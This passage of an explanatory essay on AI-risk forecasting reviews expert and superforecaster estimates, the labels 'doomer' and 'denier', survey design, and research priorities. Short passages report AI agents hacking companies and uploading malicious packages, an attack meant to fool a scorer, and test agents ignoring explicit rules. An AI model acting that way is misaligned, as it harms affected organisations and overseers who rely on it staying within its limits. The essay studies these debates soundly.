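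Blake is unusual, though, because the median skeptic would raise their estimate tenfold after a "yes", from 0.1% to 1%. This hardly affects the score because that skeptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. There is also a mathematical limit. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So for someone at 0.1%:

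Highest possible chance of a later rise to 1% = 0.1% / 1% = 10%

The small expected change therefore partly reflects the skeptics' confidence and doesn't mean they would ignore evidence. They named in advance results that would make them much more worried, which people in denial avoid doing.

The questions that mattered most to one group often mattered little to the other. Each cell in the table below gives the group's median probability of a "yes" by 2030, followed by its median probability of existential catastrophe if the answer is "yes".

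| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 5%, then 1% | 30%, then 28% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 20%, then 0.75% | 40%, then 25% |
| Will METR or a similar group find the dangerous abilities described above? | 1%, then 1% | 25%, then 25% |
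| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 3%, then 0.1% | 20%, then 6% |
| Will major powers fight a declared war lasting at least a year? | 2%, then 0.2% | 11.5%, then 40% |
| Will experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle? | 5%, then 0.1% | 5%, then 2% |

The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were mostly about alignment. Solving it in principle would cut their estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the skeptics' estimate. The skeptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether AI systems would seek power in practice and not just in theory. For both groups, the most informative question was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. They might have expected such people to have learned something new, but relying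 on people they already trust also makes it harder for either group to persuade the other.

Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He seems unlikely to halve his estimate soon, though three of the other four could still settle the question with a "yes".

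In 2023, the study's concerned group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and its skeptics gave it 20%. Neither group thought success would make them much more worried about a catastrophe, and the skeptics' estimate of that risk would have been 0.12%. A skeptic whose risk estimate stayed low after AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 may therefore just be responding as the skeptics in the study expected to.

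The exact scores are not very reliable, because there were only 22 participants and many forecasts took ten minutes or less. The institute also asked about one event at a time, so it couldn't tell how much several surprises together would change anyone's mind.

### Newer expert forecasts

The institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts' median forecasts leave out a lot of variation. About half of it came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

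The panel's most recent forecasts of catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' overall figures and the forecasts by AI models in the table are from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

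| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four leading AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% can't be compared directly with the adversarial collaboration's 0.12% and 20% because the events are too different. A disaster that killed a billion people but was followed by a full recovery would count in the newer survey and not in the older study. In the 2022 tournament, changing the definition alone changed the estimates by a factor of four to six. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 but only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%.

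Superforecasters are sometimes the more worried group. In the survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. A forecaster can expect serious accidents and still think extinction very unlikely, as did the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report.

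The forecasts by AI models are harder to interpret. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to other kinds of questions. The models also learned from what people have written about AI risk, so their answers are not an independent check on it.

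Some people at AI companies give much higher estimates. In September 2026, a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Such researchers may know about systems the panel hasn't seen, but people who think AI is dangerous may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

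On timing, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at most non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and expected it in about 2050 if it did happen. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Both groups expected AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier, and the superforecasters' expectations rose about twice as much as the experts'.

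The date of 2050 is a forecast of when experts will recognize AGI, which could be later than when someone builds it, because panelists were asked to predict what the panel will later think. Such questions can cause confusion. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how it had framed one such question, and the institute corrected both that post and the report.

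### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams describes a form of skepticism that fits many of these forecasts. He begins with three claims that he calls the "superintelligence perspective": AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so people can agree that AI will increasingly help to build better AI while doubting that this will happen within a few years or lead to systems with almost unlimited abilities.

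Williams sympathizes with what he calls responsible AI skepticism. A responsible skeptic accepts that AI is improving quickly, doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, and doesn't assume that machines could never reproduce human abilities. His examples include Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan. One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he thinks none of the skeptical arguments is decisive. At most, they show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than its proponents expect. He concludes that responsible skeptics must allow that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in society's decisions.

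The adversarial collaboration supports his distinction. Its two groups mostly agreed about the direction of AI development, but their forecasts of when it would displace humans were centuries apart. The LEAP experts' estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100 also depends on speed, and is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. In their written explanations, even the optimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

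A slower pace doesn't remove the danger. The experts gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow, and the skeptics in the collaboration gave a 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years.

Still, someone could accept all of Williams's account of where AI is heading and think that it will end well. Thorstad thought APS systems would probably be feasible by 2070 but put the risk close to zero. Speed also affects what people should do now. If AI will displace humans in 2045, people working today have to do most of the preparation, whereas if it will happen in 2450, later generations can do much of it, with far better knowledge of the systems involved.

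### How much would it be worth to reduce the risk?

Many of the skeptics in the collaboration did not find their own numbers reassuring. Blake objected to the name of the other group with the words "I consider that I'm risk concerned", and another skeptic called a 1% risk high. A simple calculation, which is not from the study, shows why a low estimate can still justify a lot of effort. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and that some measure would cut the risk by a tenth:

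At 0.12%: 8 billion × 0.12% × 10% = 960,000 expected lives saved

At 20%: 8 billion × 20% × 10% = 160 million expected lives saved

Suppose a government is willing to spend up to $1 million for each life it expects to save. The costs below are also invented.

| Cost of the measure | Cost per life at 0.12% | Cost per life at 20% | Which estimate justifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | About $10,000 | About $60 | Both |
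| $500 billion | About $520,000 | About $3,100 | Both |
| $10 trillion | About $10 million | About $62,500 | Only 20% |
| $200 trillion | About $210 million | $1.25 million | Neither |

Under these assumptions, the two sides should agree about any measure that costs less than $960 billion, which could include a large program of safety research and testing. They should disagree about measures that cost between $960 billion and $160 trillion, which could include stopping AI development worldwide for decades. If the measure cut the risk by only a thousandth, these limits would be a hundred times lower, at $9.6 billion and $1.6 trillion.

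Slowing AI could also cause deaths by delaying new medicines. If a million people died as a result, slowing AI would do slightly more harm than good at a risk estimate of 0.12%, but it would still be clearly worthwhile at 20%. Counting future generations would make preventing extinction more valuable at both estimates.

One objection to this kind of reasoning is that the result depends on a number nobody can measure. The skeptics' final estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, so the same measure would save an expected 800 lives by the lowest estimate and 16 million by the highest. At 0.0001%, even the $10 billion measure would cost $12.5 million per expected life saved, and the government would reject it.

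Another objection is that a measure can save many lives on average and still probably save none. Cutting a 0.12% risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.012 percentage points, so the measure has about one chance in 8,300 of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is 20%, the chance is one in 50. Most seat belts are never needed in a crash either, but across millions of drivers they reliably save lives. Human extinction can happen only once, so the results can't average out over many cases in the same way. Someone might reasonably prefer to spend the money on a health program that would save fewer people on average but would almost certainly save some.

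Taken to an extreme, expected-value reasoning also leads to absurd results. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. However unlikely this is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make handing it over look worthwhile. One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But 0.12% is about one chance in 830, and people buy insurance against events less likely than that. Pascal's mugging is a stronger objection to acting on an estimate of one in a million, like the lowest in the skeptical group.

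The measure could also make things worse. For example, a rule that slowed only the most careful companies might let reckless ones take the lead. If a measure is 60% likely to cut the risk by a tenth and 40% likely to raise it by a tenth, its expected benefit is only a fifth as large:

At 0.12%: 960,000 × (60% − 40%) = 192,000 expected lives saved

At 20%: 160 million × (60% − 40%) = 32 million expected lives saved

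If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero at either estimate. A high p(doom) is a reason to look hard for measures that work, but it isn't evidence that any particular measure will work.

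## How do graded views get reported as two camps?

The views of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration nearly met, but each participant still took part as either "skeptical" or "concerned". The Forecasting Research Institute grouped them this way because it wanted to study a disagreement. Journalists also divide people into camps, which makes a complicated argument easier to follow, but they rarely have room to explain where they drew the line.

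### How a forecast loses its conditions

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

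These statements are consistent, just as an engineer can trust an existing bridge and fear the design for the next one. But a news report can easily give one without the other. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) began with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was Coxon's deadline, whereas Hubinger's ten-year period runs until 2036. A second article the same day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), gave Hubinger's 10% and his admission about the missing plan, but left out his view of present models. Fox LA included that view in its story, but its headline gave only the 10%.

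Readers who saw only the number could easily think Hubinger was afraid of today's chatbots, while those who saw only his comment about present models might take him for a skeptic. According to Axios, many people treated his post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing before Anthropic's share sale. People can hold either view without asking whether he was right.

The second Axios article set his figure beside others. Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10–20% chance of human extinction, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is the highest of the three, but it doesn't show that he is the most worried, because things could go really badly without human extinction. Axios explained that "doom" covers several routes to catastrophe, but the figures don't separate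 them.

Axios also pointed out that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. An invented example shows what the shorthand hides. One researcher thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or easy, with no risk. Another thinks the risk is 10% however hard alignment is:

First researcher: 50% × 20% + 50% × 0% = 10%

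Second researcher: 50% × 10% + 50% × 10% = 10%

If both researchers had to decide today whether to board, they should treat the danger as equal. But if an experiment could show whether alignment was hard, the first researcher would have a strong reason to wait for the result, because it would change their estimate to 20% or zero. It would not change the second researcher's estimate.

### Who counts as a doomer?

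News about AI sometimes has two sides. After OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, Prospect described the conflict as a debate between two rival schools, the "doomers" and the "accelerationists". That may have been a useful way to explain the boardroom conflict, but most people with opinions about AI were not involved in it.

Other guides from that year had more categories. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, written after the call for a six-month pause, described several factions that could be "fairly fluid". That September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people concerned about far-future risks from people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day.

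Three years later, the news agency AFP published a guide to the "warring camps", which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The guide also included a "cautious middle". The table compares where AFP placed some people with what they have said or done.

| Person | AFP's camp | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doomers | Runs a company that builds some of the most advanced AI models |
| Max Tegmark | Doomers | Organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause |
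| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomers | Expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques |
| Jensen Huang | Accelerationists | Sells the chips that AI companies depend on |
| Yann LeCun | Accelerationists | Calls AI takeover science fiction and the bet on language models "complete BS" |

Amodei and Yudkowsky both think AI could be catastrophic, but Yudkowsky believes companies like Amodei's are on course to kill everyone. AFP mentions the charge that Amodei is a hypocrite for building what he warns about. Part of that charge comes from putting both men under the same label. If Amodei shared Yudkowsky's view, running Anthropic would be very hard to defend. If he thinks the danger is serious but careful developers can reduce it, his work is at least consistent with his beliefs, though those beliefs could be wrong.

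The other camp has a similar problem, since it includes both Huang, whose business depends heavily on the success of language models, and LeCun, who considers those models a dead end. AFP's middle group consists of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, though OpenAI's case is more complicated. The companies share a careful public position, and someone who put the risk at 3% and wanted strict regulation would not obviously belong with them. The guide also has no category for critics like Timnit Gebru, who want to restrain AI companies but don't expect an AI takeover.

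The question used to form the camps matters more than their number. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (April 2026) divided people into power users, doubters and resisters, largely by how they use AI or whether they want it. An engineer who runs AI agents all day and fears extinction would be a power user in that grouping and a doomer in one based on beliefs about risk. Journalists sometimes mention people who fit none of the main camps. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, written for MIT Technology Review, mentions in parentheses another camp of researchers in "AI ethics", who favor regulation but think companies overstate the speed of progress.

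Opponents of the worried side also have reasons to make it look uniform. AFP reports that some accelerationists call it a well-financed "cult" and a front for companies that want to use regulation to crush their rivals.

According to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), industry insiders and political groups are spreading much of this message, which grew louder after Coxon resigned. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, so tracing the funding doesn't settle who is right.

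David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, gave a more careful answer two days after Coxon's post, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He accepted that the insiders meant what they said and were not just marketing, but argued that their sincerity was no reason to believe them. He then wrote that practically the entire AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, a claim that puts many different people back into one group.

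### Who counts as a denier?

"Denier" has a similar history on the other side. Severin Field's 2025 survey, discussed below, uses the phrase "AI risk skepticism" and cites a 2021 paper by Roman Yampolskiy for it, but its reference list gives the paper's title as "AI Risk Denialism". Even people who study the subject have used the two words almost interchangeably for years.

On September 14, 2026, the left-wing magazine The Nation used the harsher word, "deniers", in the headline *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Futrelle (2026) describes a series of incidents that began with the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. Researchers said those agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious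 packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Futrelle then turns to the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger.

"Denier" would fit someone who denied that these incidents happened, but not someone who accepted them all and thought Hubinger's forecast was far too high. Nicholas Grossman comes close to the second position. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026), he thinks the problems caused by AI are widespread and multiplying, but that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

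The Nation has also published the other view. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes an article in the magazine that compared what AI "knows" to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5. The magazine's own contributors might therefore be among the people the headline was aimed at.

The historian Rutger Bregman uses the word even more broadly. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he argues that liberals, journalists and academics now treat AI the way the political right treated climate change. In his account, skeptics first called language models mere autocomplete, then said they could never reason, then that no serious business would use them, and finally that the industry was a bubble. He compares them to climate deniers who gave up one objection only to adopt the next.

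Bregman is right that predictions of an imminent wall in AI progress have failed. If one person had retreated to a new objection each time the evidence arrived, it would look a lot like denial. But a linguist who doubts that a model understands language and an investor who thinks AI shares are too expensive are making different arguments. Treating them as one person makes it seem that someone keeps changing their objection, even if neither has changed their mind.

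Bregman also describes calls for a moratorium as the left's version of climate denial, because he thinks they assume that shouting "no" will make the future go away. Under that description, Senator Bernie Sanders could count as a denier, even though he has proposed banning superintelligence because he takes its dangers seriously. Bregman says the deepest risk is that a few owners of AI will gain enormous power over everyone else. Gebru, whom he names among the skeptics, has been warning about the power of AI companies for years.

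### Casey Newton's two camps of skeptics

The best-documented argument about such labels took place in December 2024. Just after attending a conference on AI risk in Berkeley, the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* for Platformer. He divided critics of AI into a camp that thinks AI is "fake and sucks" and another, including himself, that thinks it is "real and dangerous".

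Newton attributed a chain of claims to the first camp: that language models can't produce superintelligence, that making them larger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore probably never recover its investment. As with Carlsmith's premises, someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Newton's main example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told him that AI would "definitely" improve and doubted only that generative AI would be the kind that becomes very powerful. Newton admitted that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake, but wrote that Marcus's arguments are useful to people who do. That is a fair remark about the arguments' effect, but it doesn't make Marcus a member of the first camp.

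In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the division into two camps a false dichotomy and said skeptics tend to document AI's risks and criticize people like LeCun who play them down. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf argued that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, a position that fits neither camp.

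Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and calls himself a skeptic, answered with a much longer list. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) describes eight groups and treats Marcus as a category of his own. For each group, Riley asks whether its members think AI is fake or think it sucks.

| Group | Main concern | Fake, or sucks? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models reason and generalize poorly | No |
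| Neuroscientists and linguists | Fluent language need not involve understanding | No |
| Critics of AI art and literature | Damage to human culture | No |
| Education skeptics | Students will avoid the effort of thinking | No |
| Gebru and her colleagues | Companies use AI to gain power and oppress people | No |
| "Neo-Luddites" | The industry's business model and its effect on workers | Kind of |
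| The "Princeton school" | Real harms, but not extinction | No |
| Technical skeptics | What the systems can and can't do | No |

Only one group comes close to Newton's description. When Riley asked him to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only a journalist and a website from that group. Many of the cognitive scientists even expect artificial general intelligence eventually, though not from larger language models alone. The "Princeton school" includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject the label "skeptic."

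Riley's list describes people he knows or reads, so it can't show how common each view is. He is also a little too easy on the skeptics, because a person can believe that AI is real and still badly underestimate it, which was Newton's more important complaint. Newton noted that GPT-4 could answer the questions Marcus had used to embarrass earlier models. Marcus replied that developers had probably trained it on those examples and that it still failed at similar ones. Progress since then supports Newton's warning against judging AI by its current failures, but the warning would have been just as strong if he hadn't divided people into two camps. Newton ended by saying that both camps agree AI could go really badly.

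### How a survey question can assume the answer

Surveys can record finer differences of opinion than headlines can, but only on the questions researchers choose to ask. In January 2024, many news stories about an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the survey had asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. The news stories left out disempowerment. They also presented the median answer as the opinion of researchers in general, although half the respondents had given 5% or less.

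Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI research society AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, and he said almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion.

There is nothing wrong with a conditional question as long as the condition survives. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 10% chance of extinction if someone does:

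Overall chance of extinction by this route = 40% × 10% = 4%

If she answers a survey on the assumption that the machine exists, 10% is the right answer. A reporter who leaves out the assumption will make her sound two and a half times as worried as she is. Better wording wouldn't fix Dietterich's other objection, that respondents don't have to support their estimates and most of them probably don't analyze the risks carefully.

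Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said the survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She hadn't answered her own invitation, and suggested that busy senior researchers often wouldn't. About 20,000 people received invitations, and only around 14% responded. If people who reject a survey's assumptions don't respond, the results will come mostly from people who accept them.

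Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether AI researchers worry about existential risk and that at least one survey should ask. She also pointed to her own article on the arguments against expecting extinction. Both points are reasonable, and without asking, people would have to guess what researchers think. The magazine's headline had its own problem, since it stated that the survey "exaggerates" the risk while the line below said only that the survey "may have been biased".

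### Do two camps exist?

None of this rules out that experts really do fall into two groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most direct test. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in AI or had published on it, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

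Field found two clusters of belief. People who expected future AI to be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that humans could always turn it off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to believe that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and to be concerned about catastrophe.

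However, these are clusters of statements, and they don't show that people fall into two groups. Height and weight are correlated, but the population doesn't divide into tall, heavy people and short, light ones. Field also drew his network of beliefs from the statements with the strongest correlations, which makes the pattern look neater than it would with all nine. The belief that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, for example, had little connection with the others.

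The answers to two statements also overlap. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If everyone answered both:

Smallest possible overlap = 77% + 43% − 100% = 20%

So at least a fifth of the experts thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. That includes nearly half of those who called the risks overstated. The two views are compatible. Field notes that Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99%, while LeCun puts it below 1%. Someone who puts it at 5% could find Yampolskiy's figure absurd and still want researchers to work on the problem. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% thought both that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

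The experts' answers were also too closely grouped to form two camps at opposite extremes. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.19 for the statement that risks are overstated and no higher than 1.32 for any of the nine statements. It would have been 2 if half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. A milder split is still possible, because a group divided evenly between "agree" and "disagree" would have a standard deviation of 1.

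The clearest gap was between the safety researchers and everyone else:

| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Researchers should be concerned about them | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The academics and industry staff leaned slightly toward calling the risks overstated and more strongly toward taking them seriously. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded Field's work. The response rate was about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

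### Are skeptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field's most debatable claim is that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract describes this as only 21% having "heard of" it.) Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

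This fits his explanation, but worry could also come first, since people who fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. And because the whole sample contained only about 25 people who knew the term "scalable oversight", the ten or so safety researchers could account for much of the difference. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with the other:

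(−0.23)² ≈ 5%

People can also know an argument without knowing its vocabulary. More than half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, though most didn't know the technical term for a closely related idea. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could accuse them of ignorance too.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings produced no clear change of opinion. Field suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to revise their beliefs, but a text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test of any explanation. The adversarial collaboration was a better test, and its skeptics barely changed their estimates after weeks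 of considering the arguments.

### What do the labels do to people?

Climate researchers have argued about this for longer. In 2010, Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff criticized a study that had divided climate experts into those convinced and those unconvinced by the evidence. They argued that this division, and the loose use of "denier", "skeptic" and "contrarian", oversimplified people's views and made the debate more polarized. In a 2015 review of the labels used in climate debates, Candice Howarth and Amelia Sharman raised a similar concern that labels make it easier to dismiss people than to find out why they hold their views. Both papers argue that labels have these effects without measuring them, but the same could plausibly happen in debates over AI. Someone who accepts most of an argument has little reason to say so if their remaining doubt will get them called a denier anyway.

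Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher whom Riley lists among the skeptics of AI art, has seen something similar in policy meetings. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) reports that people who raise doubts about claims of coming superintelligence apologize for sounding like skeptics and insist that they aren't. He thinks the apology earns them credibility by showing loyalty to the group, but makes it harder to challenge weak claims. It also keeps others in the meeting from knowing how many people share the doubt.

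His evidence is one person's experience, and people apologize in meetings for many reasons. He also compares attending a conference on artificial general intelligence to attending a service for someone else's faith. He calls the people there well-meaning experts and says they are not frauds, but a researcher with a carefully argued estimate of 5% might resent being labeled a "believer" as much as a skeptic resents "denier".

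## What does the two-camp picture do to research priorities?

Skeptics of AI risk doubt different things, and each doubt calls for different research. A funder who knows only that people are skeptics can't tell which study to pay for.

### Matching research to doubts

People who doubt that very powerful AI is near have reason to measure what AI can do now. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change society slowly, helped start CRUX in 2026. Its 17 researchers, who have differing expectations about AI, test AI agents on long, messy real-world tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. If a task is precise enough for a computer to score, companies can train their systems on tasks just like it. An agent that could do the work might also fail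 because a website asks it to prove that it is human.

In the first CRUX test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had approved it. One success shows that an agent can do this, but not how often it would succeed. A later CRUX study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the same research problem as an existing study and compared the results. The agents ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. Narayanan and Kapoor had named recursive self-improvement as the development most likely to prove them wrong, so they are now testing for early signs of it.

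Addressing doubts about power-seeking requires experiments on how AI systems behave. The closest recent example is the 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, took part in it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). But the investigators studied an attack that had already happened, so they couldn't change the conditions to see how the agents' behavior changed. In an experiment, researchers could offer agents extra access that would help only with later tasks and see whether they took it. That would test for power-seeking more directly than studying an attack meant to fool a scorer.

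Someone who expects people to recover from AI disasters should want to know how good people's defenses are. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a program on resilience to biological and cyber attacks. In June 2026 the foundation was preparing more than $130 million in grants, but it had not published a list of them by November, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, runs a smaller fund and has named its projects. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a California Institute of Technology project that uses AI to detect certain biological threats. Such a detector could be useful whether a terrorist or a rogue AI had made the pathogen.

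Finally, people who blame companies and governments for the danger need research on institutions. In 2026 Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations, made its first grants, worth $18 million. The money supports policy research, journalism that holds AI developers to account, and help for communities that want a say in AI standards, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

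| Doubt | Useful research | Recent example | A result that should weaken the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI is near | Tests of what AI can do | CRUX | Agents complete original research without help |
| AI systems will seek power | Experiments on behavior | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Agents take access they don't need for the task |
| People would lose control permanently | Studies of defense and recovery | OpenAI Foundation's resilience program | Defenders repeatedly fail to remove an AI from their systems |
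| AI's own goals are the main cause | Work on companies and laws | Humanity AI | Systems misbehave even at careful companies |

Dividing people into believers and deniers hides these differences. A believer may see no reason to fund a denier's research, even though the denier may be the most likely to notice a flaw in a test of capabilities. Skeptics also lose out if they dismiss every experiment on power-seeking as science fiction, because such experiments are the evidence they say is missing.

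### The Distraction Argument

Some critics object to the amount of attention that existential risk gets, whichever premise researchers study. Swoboda and colleagues found this objection in a 2023 editorial in Nature, in remarks by Timnit Gebru and in a 2024 blog post by David Thorstad. They call it the Distraction Argument. Slightly condensed, it is:

1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies focus public debate on future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
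2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that discussion of existential risk distracts people from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. Companies also have to deal with embarrassing present failures. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called some of the images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Politicians have continued to pass laws about deepfakes.

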